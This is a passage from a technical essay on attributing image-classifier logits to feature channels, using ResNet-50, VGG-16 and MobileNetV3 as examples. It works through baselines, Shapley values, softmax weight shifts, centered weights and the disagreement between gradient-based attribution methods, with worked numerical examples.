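A general formula makes the choice explicit. For any baseline activations $r_k$,

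$$z_c = \Big(b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}r_k\Big) + \sum_k w_{ck}(F_k - r_k).$$

The part in large brackets is the logit at the baseline, and each remaining term is a channel contribution. The contributions are $w_{ck}F_k$ when $r_k = 0$ and $w_{ck}(F_k - \bar F_k)$ when $r_k = \bar F_k$. The second form measures how much the channel's deviation from its mean moved the logit. Adding a constant to the channel's activation no longer changes its contribution, because the mean shifts by the same amount.

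Suppose the means of the three channels are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2. For "dog", the contributions are then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, −1 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, plus a constant of 2.05. Channel 1's contribution falls from 3 to 0.75 because most of its activity is normal for this network.

The explanation of the prediction changes too. Measured from zero, channel 2 is the reason the network prefers "cat", since it lowers the dog logit by 0.5 and raises the cat logit by 1. Measured from the mean, channel 2 contributes nothing to either logit, because its activation is exactly average. The constants, which are the same for every picture, are 2.05 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat", so "cat" starts ahead and channel 1 narrows the gap. Both accounts are correct. The first compares the picture with one in which no channel is active, and the second compares it with an average picture.

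The mean also depends on which pictures are averaged. Averaging over all of ImageNet helps explain why a picture scores higher for "dog" than other pictures do, while averaging over only dog pictures would show how it differs from a typical dog picture.

### Shapley values of a linear head

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the players who produced it together. It adds the players one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the total. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists four conditions and notes that only this rule satisfies all four. The first is efficiency, the game-theoretic name for completeness, which means that the values add up to the total with all players minus the total with none. The others are that a player who never changes the total gets nothing, that interchangeable players get equal amounts,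 and that if one game is a weighted sum of others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Computing Shapley values exactly can require evaluating every subset of players, and 2,048 channels have $2^{2048}$ subsets. A linear head makes this unnecessary. If each channel stays at its baseline $r_k$ until it joins the subset, adding channel $k$ changes the logit by $w_{ck}(F_k - r_k)$, regardless of which channels joined before it. The channel's Shapley value is the average of this change over all joining orders, so it also equals $w_{ck}(F_k - r_k)$.

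Cai treats positions in the feature maps, rather than channels, as the players in the Shapley calculation, and uses a baseline of zero. Just before average pooling, each position's Shapley value is its gradient times its activation, summed over channels. This equals the class activation map up to a constant factor, so the split by position and the split by channel have the same justification.

None of this requires the channels to be independent. Independence matters only if missing channels are instead handled by taking the expected logit given the activations of the channels that have joined. If the channels are independent, the expected value of each missing one is its mean, and the contributions are again $w_{ck}(F_k - \bar F_k)$. With correlated channels, the expected values depend on the known activations, so the contributions differ.

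In an extreme case, two channels always have the same activation, with a mean of 0.5, and both are at 1.5 in this picture. The first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. With a fixed mean baseline, their contributions are 1 and 0. Under the expectation-based definition, learning either channel's activation raises the expected logit by 1, and learning the other afterwards adds nothing. Each channel's Shapley value is therefore 0.5, even though the second doesn't affect the logit. These values may be sensible for showing which channels carry information about the score, but the fixed baseline is better for showing what the head added up.

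### A baseline of high uncertainty

An average image may still favor some classes. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, instead measure contributions from a point where the network's prediction is highly uncertain. These contributions explain the difference between the input's logit and the logit at that point, so the bias term cancels.

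Their method splits this difference by concept instead of by channel. For each concept, it learns a direction in activation space and a linear detector. To get the baseline for an image, it moves the features at every position to a point where every detector is at its threshold, then sets negative activations to zero. During training, it adjusts the directions to make the network's prediction at such points as uncertain as possible.

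In one example, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes gave a picture of a baseball field a logit of 19.7, against 0.0003 at the baseline. Concepts could contribute by being absent, as "train" and "forest road" did. The concepts left 0.2816 unexplained. The method also needed a correction for imperfect training, which reversed the sign of some contributions, including those of "sky" and "wall". Those complications come from using learned directions. Splitting the same difference by channel would be exact, with contributions $w_{ck}(F_k - r_k)$.

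But uncertainty alone doesn't determine the baseline. In the dog-and-cat example, many combinations of activations give the two classes equal logits, and the last two rows of this table use two of them.

| Baseline for channels 1, 2, 3 | Dog logit at baseline | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias absorbed: −0.07, 0.09, −0.02 | 0 | 3.10 | −0.41 | 0.51 |
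| Mean: 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Equal logits: 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equal logits: 2, 0.433, 1 | 3.27 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 3.2. In the last row, channel 1 contributes nothing because its activation is the same in the baseline and the image. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid an arbitrary baseline by tying it to their concept detectors, but the contributions then depend on which detectors they use.

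### Rescaling a channel

Rescaling a channel is less troublesome than shifting it. If one multiplies the channel's activations by a positive number $a$ and divides its weights by $a$, then

$$\frac{w_{ck}}{a}\,(aF_k) = w_{ck}F_k.$$

The contribution stays the same with or without a mean baseline, since the mean grows by the same factor as the channel. In ResNet-50, this would require rescaling the channel in all three blocks of the last stage and adjusting the filters that take it as input, but every logit would stay the same.

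A channel's weight or activation alone can therefore be almost any size. Channel 1 has an activation of 2 and a dog weight of 1.5. If its activation were 200 and its weight 0.015, it would have by far the largest activation and the smallest weight, but it would still contribute 3 to the dog logit.

*Fix your classifier* (2018) reports that a ResNet-50 whose last-layer weights stayed fixed during training reached 75.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the ordinary version. The earlier layers learned channels that suited the fixed weights, so the size of a final weight needn't reflect anything the network learned about the class.

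The baseline of Wang and colleagues changes when a channel is rescaled, because it is the suitable origin closest to zero and rescaling changes which one is closest. Multiplying channel 1 by 100 and dividing its weights by 100 would change the dog contributions from 3.10, −0.41 and 0.51 to 3.00, −0.40 and 0.60.

Sum and mean pooling differ only by a factor of the same kind. On a 7 by 7 grid, the sum is 49 times the mean, so a network with sum pooling needs weights 49 times smaller to produce the same logits. Combining weights from one version with pooled activations from the other makes the contributions wrong by that factor. The choice also matters when the image size changes. Chowdhury and colleagues used bird images 448 pixels wide, for which ResNet-50's last grid is 14 by 14. With the same weights and average activation as on a 7 by 7 grid, the contributions would be four times as large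 under sum pooling but unchanged under mean pooling.

### Comparing contributions between models

Multiplying all the logits by the same factor scales every contribution by that factor. Many systems divide the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the dog contributions become 1.5, −0.25 and 0.25, the bias becomes 0.1, and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.450 to 0.475. The order of the channels stays the same. If the temperature were built into the weights and biases, one could not tell from the network that a contribution of 1.5 used to be 3.

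Some classifiers compute the cosine similarity between the features and each class's weights, then multiply it by a constant scale. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) warns that a margin measured before this multiplication is not interchangeable with one measured after it. Channel contributions measured before and after it are not interchangeable either.

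Channel contributions can be hard to compare even between two models with the same architecture. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, trained with different recipes. Their logits may differ in scale, and channel 500 may detect different things in each. Dividing each contribution by the standard deviation of the class's logit over a fixed set of images would remove a common scale factor, but it would not match up the channels.

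### Percentage shares

Dividing each contribution by the logit seems to solve the problem of scale, since any temperature cancels. For "dog", the three channels contribute 94, −16 and 16 percent of the logit, and the bias contributes 6 percent. These percentages are still readable, although a share of −16 percent is already odd.

Another picture has activations of 3, 4.9 and 0.6. The dog contributions are 4.5, −4.9 and 0.3, and with the bias they add up to 0.1. Channel 1's share of the logit is therefore 4,500 percent, and channel 2's is −4,900 percent. If channel 2 were slightly more active, at 5.2, the logit would be −0.2 and channel 1's share would be −2,250 percent, although channel 1 would still raise the logit by 4.5.

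Shares can distort results even when a method uses them only as an intermediate step. Kindermans and colleagues describe a form of relevance propagation that divides each term by the sum of the terms, excluding the bias, then multiplies by the full output. This spreads the bias over the channels in proportion to their contributions. For the original picture, the dog values become 3.2, −0.53 and 0.53, which looks harmless. For the picture with a logit of 0.1, the channels sum to −0.1, so the rule multiplies every contribution by −1. Channel 1 gets −4.5 and channel 2 gets 4.9, both with the wrong sign.

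Shares also depend on the zero point. Channel 1 accounts for 94 percent of the original dog logit when measured from zero and 23 percent when measured from the mean. Adding 3 to every class's bias would cut the 94 percent to 48 percent without changing any probability. Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps shares between 0 and 100 percent, but it hides the signs, and the shares are no longer fractions of the logit. It is safer to give contributions in logit units, with the baseline and the logit at that baseline.

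### What determines the sign

With a zero baseline, a contribution in ResNet-50 never has the opposite sign to its weight, because of the ReLU. With a mean baseline, a channel with a positive weight has a negative contribution whenever its activation is below the mean. If channel 1 had an activation of 1 instead of 2, its contribution to the dog logit would be 1.5 with the zero baseline and −0.75 with the mean baseline.

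With other activation functions, a positive weight can give a negative contribution even when the baseline is zero. EfficientNet uses swish, which multiplies its input $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$. Its output is negative for every negative input and reaches a minimum of about −0.28 near $x = -1.28$. A channel at that minimum at every spatial position, with a weight of 2, would contribute −0.56. This is hard to interpret as evidence against the class, because a much more negative input would bring the contribution back toward zero.

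If a classifier answers a yes-or-no question with a single logit and a threshold of zero, a negative logit means "no", so negative contributions support that answer. Looking only for positive contributions would then find the channels that favored "yes". *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) takes this into account when it computes activation maps for such classifiers.

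## Softmax classifiers with equal probabilities and unequal channel contributions

Shifting a channel's zero point changes its contributions but not the logits. In a softmax classifier, another kind of change alters both the contributions and the logits but leaves every probability the same.

Suppose we add the same number $\delta$ to channel $k$'s weight for every class. The logit of class $c$ becomes

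$$z_c' = b_c + (w_{ck}+\delta)F_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_{cj}F_j = z_c + \delta F_k.$$

The increase $\delta F_k$ varies between pictures but is the same for all classes within one picture, so it cancels in the softmax. The channel's contribution to every class still changes by $\delta F_k$, and a large enough $\delta$ reverses the contribution's sign.

In the dog-and-cat example, subtracting 2 from both of channel 1's weights gives:

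| | Dog, original | Cat, original | Dog, altered | Cat, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Channel 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Channel 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias term | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Probability | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.550 |

The dog logit minus the cat logit is −0.2 in both heads. Channel 1 looks like the strongest evidence for "dog" in the original head and the strongest evidence against it in the altered head. The two heads give the same probabilities for every picture, so no one could tell them apart from the probabilities alone.

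Measuring from the mean doesn't help. With a mean of 1.5 for channel 1, its dog contribution goes from 0.75 to −0.25.

ResNet-50 has one free number of this kind for each of its 2,048 channels, plus one for the bias terms. Class activation maps have the same problem. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged, whatever the grid. Editing the weights of a linear head can only add a weighted sum of the picture's feature maps. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps and only 49 positions, so for a given picture some choice of weights will usually produce any desired map.

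### Moving an explanation into the corner

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2024) deliberately changed the logits of a VGG19 trained on ImageNet without changing its probabilities. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". The paper shows only a few pictures, but the probabilities stay the same for any image because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

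Further training would not undo the edit, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has no gradient with respect to the added quantity. Lerma and Lucas distinguish their result from the case of a classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark. A map that highlights the watermark correctly exposes a fault in that classifier, whereas in their example the classifier has no such fault and the map is wrong about what decides the class.

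Maps computed from the probabilities did not change, and Lerma and Lucas consider them more robust for that reason. For a linear head, the gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial F_k} = p_c\Big(w_{ck} - \sum_d p_d\, w_{dk}\Big),$$

and a number added to all of channel $k$'s weights cancels inside the brackets. The drawback is that the gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is confident. With two classes it equals $p_\text{dog}\,p_\text{cat}$ times the difference between the two weights. That factor is about 0.25 in the example, but if the dog logit were 7 above the cat logit it would be about 0.0009, and every channel would seem irrelevant.

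*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, shows that comparing with a baseline instead of taking a gradient has a related problem. Take a sigmoid applied to the sum of two inputs, each with a baseline of 0. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets credit for the whole rise in probability, from 0.5 to 1. If both are 100, each gets credit for only 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore computed contributions to the logits and removed the arbitrary shift in another way.

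### Centered weights and logit differences

Their repair is to subtract from each weight the channel's average weight over all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde w_{ck} = w_{ck} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_d w_{dk}.$$

Subtracting a channel's mean weight across classes from each of its weights doesn't change the probabilities, because it shifts every class logit by the same amount. Two heads that differ only by a constant added to all of a channel's weights, which can vary by channel, therefore have the same centered weights. A channel with equal weights for all classes correctly gets a contribution of zero, because it can't affect any probability.

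Alternatively, one can split the difference between two logits:

$$z_c - z_d = (b_c - b_d) + \sum_k (w_{ck}-w_{dk})F_k.$$

Applied to the example, with the bias terms centered in the same way, the two repairs give:

| | Dog | Cat | Dog, centered | Cat, centered | Dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Channel 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
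| Bias term | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The altered head with the negative contributions gives the same last three columns. Channel 3 adds 0.5 to both classes' logits, so it does not affect the outcome. Channel 1 contributes 3 to one class but adds most of that amount to the other as well, so channel 2 affects the outcome more.

With only two classes, the centered contributions are half the differences between the classes. With more classes, centering and differencing can disagree. For example, a channel that responds to dog faces might have a weight of 1 for each of 100 dog breeds and 0 for 900 other classes. The average weight is 0.1, so the centered weight for any breed is 0.9, and an activation of 2 contributes 1.8. In the difference between two terriers, the same channel contributes nothing. It helps explain why the network predicted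 a dog, but not why it predicted one terrier over the other. To explain a narrow decision, I would use the difference from the runner-up. Centered contributions are better for describing what separates a class from the rest of the list. They also depend on that list, so adding 500 more dog breeds would lower the channel's centered weight for every existing breed.

Setpal and Liu apply both repairs to class activation maps and call the results ContrastiveCAMs. They then write the probability of a class in terms of its differences from all the classes:

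$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_d e^{-(z_c-z_d)}},$$

where each difference $z_c - z_d$ is the sum over positions of one contrastive map. The same formula works by channel, since each difference is also a sum over channels. Their version assumes a head without bias terms, and a ResNet-50 has them. In the example, the channels alone would give "dog" a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378. Including the bias difference of 0.3 gives the correct 0.450.

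A class's softmax probability depends on the differences between its logit and each of the other logits, so its centered logit alone doesn't determine the probability. With three classes, centered logits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 give the first class a probability of 0.69, while 1, 1 and −2 give it 0.49.

An earlier method, *DiffGradCAM* (2025), also replaces the class logit with a function that depends on the other classes' logits, and computes Grad-CAM weights from that function. Setpal and Liu object that Grad-CAM maps don't generally add up to the logit. This hardly matters for a ResNet-50, since its Grad-CAM weights are proportional to the class weights.

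Setpal and Liu mainly wanted a better way to train classifiers. Their loss function penalizes contrastive contributions from outside the object, whether positive or negative. They tested it on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with every bird in the training set shown in its usual habitat. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.7 to 73.3 percent on birds in the wrong habitat but fell from 98.7 to 94.4 percent on birds in their usual habitat. On ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 75.8 percent.

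They suspect that older methods of this kind do poorly on ImageNet because they use maps that a common shift can distort. The evidence is mixed. On the pictures with replaced backgrounds, two older methods scored slightly below ordinary training with a 7 by 7 grid, but above it with a 14 by 14 grid.

### Training a second head

Oh and Noh describe two distortions in softmax-based maps. In "additive logit shift", adding a number $\delta$ to a channel's weights for all classes brightens or dims the map wherever that channel is active. In "sign collapse", subtracting a large number from those weights turns the positive ones negative, so regions that the map used to highlight disappear. Mathematically, both are the same operation with a different size and sign of $\delta$.

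They train a second head instead of centering the weights. It has the same architecture as the first but new weights, and it ends in a separate sigmoid for each class. The convolutional layers and the original softmax head stay frozen. The new branch is trained as a binary classifier for each class, with positive examples weighted more heavily because each ImageNet picture is positive for one class and negative for the other 999. At test time, they take the class from the softmax head and compute the map from the sigmoid branch after setting its negative weights to zero.

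Adding the same amount to a channel's weight for every class leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the probabilities from a sigmoid head. In the example, adding 1 to channel 1's weight for every class would raise the dog logit by 2 and so raise the dog probability, which depends on no other class's logit. Changing a channel's weight also changes the probabilities in a two-class network with a single logit and a sigmoid. Setpal and Liu point out that such a logit is already contrastive. In the example, it would be the dog-minus-cat difference of −0.2, whose sigmoid is the same 0.450 as before. In both kinds of sigmoid network, one can still shift a channel's zero point and change the biases to match.

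To test the maps, Oh and Noh multiplied each picture by its map, so that mostly the highlighted parts remained visible, and measured by what percentage the class score fell. A smaller average drop is better. For ordinary class activation maps, the results were:

| Network | Pictures | Average drop, softmax head | Average drop, sigmoid branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 44.17 | 13.86 |
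| ResNet-50 | Cars (Stanford Cars) | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| VGG-16 | Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 45.36 | 37.20 |
| VGG-16 | Cars (Stanford Cars) | 31.45 | 43.58 |

The average drop fell in 17 of 20 comparisons when four other kinds of map were included. That is a good result, but it doesn't support the paper's claim of improvement "without exception or trade-offs".

It is less clear that restoring the signs contributed much to the gain. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified the picture correctly and located the object in 47.7 percent of pictures with maps from the softmax head, and in 49.4 percent with maps from the sigmoid branch. When Oh and Noh kept the branch's negative weights instead of setting them to zero, the figure was only 39.8 percent. So the signed weights, which the branch was supposed to make meaningful, gave worse maps than the softmax weights. They don't report results for the original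 softmax weights with the negative ones set to zero, so the clamping may account for much of the gain.

A more basic objection is that the branch's contributions add up to the branch's logit, but the softmax head determines the predicted class. The branch uses the same channels but weights them for a different task, separating each class from everything else rather than ranking the classes against each other. It could even score "cat" above "dog" in a picture where its contributions are used to explain "dog". Oh and Noh do not report how often the two heads agree.

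Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, trained linear heads on identical pretrained networks and found that yes-or-no losses can give much more class-specific explanations than softmax. If changing only the head can change the explanation this much, we shouldn't use one head to explain another's decision. A sigmoid branch may well be better for finding the object, but centered weights are better for explaining a softmax classifier's decision because they come from that classifier and reproduce its probabilities exactly.

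### What ordinary training does to the shift

So far, the shifts have been hypothetical or deliberate. Whether a trained network has a large one depends on how it was trained.

The usual loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the right class. Its gradient with respect to one weight of a linear head is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\,F_k,$$

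where $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to one and so do the $y_c$, so the gradients for channel $k$ add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the channel's average weight.

Suppose the picture in the example is labelled "dog" and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. The gradients for channel 1 are −1.1 for "dog" and 1.1 for "cat". One step moves the dog weight from 1.5 to 1.61 and the cat weight from 1 to 0.89, so their average stays at 1.25.

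Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Since the loss has no effect on the average weight, decay is the only thing that moves it. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the result

$$\bar w_k(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar w_k(0),$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average weight of channel $k$ over the classes, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The pictures and labels don't appear in the formula at all. Kunin and colleagues checked it by training a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The sums of the last layer's weights over the classes followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

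A typical ResNet-50 recipe makes 90 passes through ImageNet in batches of 256 images, with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold after 30 passes and again after 60. With these settings, the formula gives a final average of about 19 percent of its initial value. Most recipes also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At the common setting of 0.9, momentum makes the average shrink about ten times as fast, leaving less than a millionth of its initial value.

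The centered head also has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the equivalent heads. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) show in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that this sum splits into a part that no common shift can change and a part that depends only on the averages, which are zero in the centered head. For channel 1, the sum is 3.25 with the original weights, 1.5 and 1, and 0.125 with the centered weights, 0.25 and −0.25. A penalty on squared weights therefore favors the centered head, since the rest of the loss is the same for all equivalent heads.

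For a ResNet-50 trained this way, raw and centered contributions should be nearly the same, so the arbitrary shift is mostly a theoretical concern. The dog-and-cat weights are not typical of such a network because their averages are well above zero. This is another reason to doubt that removing a shift explains Oh and Noh's gains, because if their softmax heads had been trained with plain gradient descent and weight decay, there would have been little shift to remove.

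Without weight decay, the average stays at its initial value. This is often harmless because random initial weights largely cancel. The average of 1,000 independent weights centered on zero is typically about 3 percent as large as a single weight. But with two classes the weights cancel much less, and a head initialized from pretrained weights keeps any shift they contain.

Adaptive optimizers are a bigger problem. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the cat weight's recent gradients have been half as large as the dog weight's, equal and opposite gradients produce a cat step twice as large as the dog step. The steps no longer cancel, so the average drifts.

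*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) measured this drift in language models, whose last layer has one row of weights for each word or word fragment. With ordinary Adam, the length of the average row was 63 to 82 percent of the rows' average length. When all rows shared the same step scaling, it fell to between 1 and 3 percent. Extremely unequal word frequencies make the drift worse, so I expect less of it in an image classifier with balanced classes. A classifier with very common and very rare classes could be closer to the language models.

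The drift can also interfere with training. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trace a known instability in language models, where the logits grow out of control, to a large average row. In their experiments, subtracting the average row from every row after each training step prevented this without changing the probabilities. They also note that the average logit over all classes equals the dot product of the average row and the features. In an image classifier, then, if a picture's average logit minus the average bias is far from zero, the raw contributions include a sizeable common part.

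Weight decay does not protect against deliberate edits made after training. If someone hides a shift in the head's ordinary weights, further training with decay will slowly erase it. Further training would not erase the connection that Lerma and Lucas added, because its multiplier of 10 is a fixed constant.

Centering the weights before computing contributions removes any shift common to all classes, and it takes one subtraction per weight. It requires the logits to go straight into softmax. Kadav and colleagues point out that some language models first squash each logit into a limited range, in which case a common shift changes the probabilities. Two heads that are equivalent at full precision can also behave quite differently once compressed. When Kadav and colleagues stored the last layer of the language model XGLM with four bits per weight and kept the rest of the model at higher precision,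 centering beforehand cut the divergence from the original probabilities from 2.13 to 0.14.

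## VGG-16: first-order contributions through a head with hidden layers

With a linear head, the choice of zero point or a common shift in the weights can change the channel contributions, but they always add up exactly. VGG-16 has two hidden layers between its feature maps and its logits, so its head doesn't give an exact sum over channels.

### Two heads with hidden layers

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and researchers still use it to test explanation methods. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid. Its head is of the older, larger kind, which passes all these activations as one list $a$ through fully connected layers, in this case three:

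$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a+b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2), \qquad z = W_3h_2+b_3.$$

The two hidden layers have 4,096 units each, and the output layer produces the 1,000 logits $z$. These three layers contain about 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters.

MobileNetV3-Large, a 2019 network for phones, has a smaller head of the same kind. It averages each of its 960 channels over positions, as ResNet-50 does, but then passes the averages through a hidden layer of 1,280 units before the final linear layer. Global average pooling alone therefore doesn't guarantee an exact split of the logit by channel.

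In both networks the logit is still an exact sum over the units of the last hidden layer, because only a linear layer follows them. In VGG-16 the sum has 4,096 terms and a bias. But these units have no feature maps, and each one combines activations from every channel and position, so it is hard to say what a given unit detects.

Each convolutional channel in VGG-16 has a feature map, but the class logit is not an exact sum of channel contributions. A hidden unit in the head is active only if the combined input from all channels exceeds its threshold, so the effect of one channel depends on the activations of the others.

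### The first-order approximation

The usual substitute comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear function with the same value and slopes there. For the logit of one class,

$$z(a') \approx z(a) + \sum_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}\,(a'_i-a_i).$$

Now let $a'$ be the same activations with channel $k$ set to zero. Only that channel's terms remain, and the predicted fall in the logit is

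$$G_k = \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

This contribution is the gradient times the activation, summed over the channel's positions. With pooling it simplifies to $F_k\,\partial z/\partial F_k$, and if the head is also linear, it is again $w_{ck}F_k$.

A Taylor expansion is reliable only near the point where one takes the slopes, and zero may be far from that point. In *Libra-CAM*, Lee and Han replace zero with the activations of a training picture that has a low probability for the class. They prove that the error vanishes as the comparison point moves from that reference toward the picture being explained. They then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, so the map is the same whether the comparison point is a tiny step away or at the reference itself. The proof covers only the tiny step, so it gives no assurance about the full difference between the two pictures.

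### A bias that depends on the image

For a head with only ReLUs, one can say exactly what the approximation leaves out. For a given picture, each hidden unit is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Then

$$z = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,a \;+\; \big(W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3\big).$$

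The matrix in front of $a$ holds the gradients of the logits. For a single class, this becomes

$$z(a) = a\cdot\nabla z(a) + \beta(a),$$

where $\beta(a)$ is the class's entry in the large brackets. It collects the biases of the active units, weighted by their effect on the logit. Since different pictures activate different units, $\beta$ varies from picture to picture, unlike the bias term of a linear head.

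In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) prove this identity for any layer of a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. They also released a script that subtracts both parts from the logit for any picture and class, and the result should be zero. The identity also holds with max pooling, because for a given picture it only selects certain activations.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, go further and list a separate term for every bias in the network. They extend the method to other activation functions by adding an "implicit bias", which is the function's output minus its slope times its input. MobileNetV3's hidden layer needs such terms because it uses hard-swish, which equals $x(x+3)/6$ for inputs between −3 and 3. At an input of 1, the output is 0.667 and slope times input is 0.833, so the implicit bias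 is −0.167. Gradient times activation would therefore leave a remainder in MobileNetV3 even if every bias parameter were zero.

### One logit, four sets of contributions

A head with two pooled channels and one hidden unit is enough to make the standard attribution methods disagree:

$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1+F_2-3).$$

At $F=(2,2)$ the hidden unit receives 1 and the logit is 2. The second column of contributions in the table is for $F=(2.5,\,1.5)$, where the logit is also 2.

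| Method | Contributions at (2, 2) | Contributions at (2.5, 1.5) | Logit minus their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 4 and 4 | 5 and 3 | −6 |
| Ablation to zero | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 and 1 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley values from zero | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

On a linear head, all four would give the same values apart from the bias. Here they differ because they answer different questions.

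Gradient times activation measures how the logit responds to small proportional changes. At (2, 2) the slope is 2 for each channel, so each channel's gradient times activation is 4, and raising one activation by 1 percent raises the logit by 0.04. Removing a channel cannot lower the logit by 4, because the whole logit is only 2. The remainder, $\beta=-6$, comes from the threshold of 3 and is not the logit at zero activation, which is 0. With a linear head, a channel's gradient times activation equals the amount the logit would lose if the channel were removed.

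Ablation measures the effect of removing one channel while keeping the other. Removing either channel lowers the hidden unit's input to −1 and the logit to 0. Each effect equals the whole logit, so adding the two counts it twice.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up the rise from 0 to 2. Integrated gradients follow a path that raises both channels together from zero. The hidden unit is inactive for the first three quarters of the path, and the slope is 2 over the last quarter, so each channel gets 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1. Shapley values average each channel's contribution over the two orders in which the channels can be added. The first channel added contributes 0 and the second contributes 2, so each averages 1. At (2.5, 1.5), integrated gradients give the more active channel a larger share, but the Shapley values are still equal because neither channel can activate the unit alone.

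Ablation is the right method for testing whether the network would still recognize the object without a certain feature. Integrated gradients or Shapley values are better for accounting for the full logit. Gradient times activation takes the least compute of the four methods, but it is the hardest to interpret when $\beta$ is large.

The first-order contribution can also be far too small. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times activation is zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

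Integrated gradients can also behave oddly, ranking two inputs differently at points where the same linear formula applies. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. The attributions are 10 and 6 at (4, 4) but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret prove that one score per input cannot, in general, be complete and also depend only on the local linear formula, so they report the biases separately.

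The label "Shapley" does not always mean the values in the last row of the table. Cai derives Shapley values after replacing the logit of every subset of positions with its first-order approximation, and the result is simply gradient times activation. Applied to the two channels, the same derivation gives 4 and 4. Cai's improved method adds a second-order correction for curvature, but the logit of a ReLU head has no curvature except exactly at the thresholds, so the correction would be zero here. (Cai applies it to the logit plus the log probability, which does have curvature because of the softmax.)

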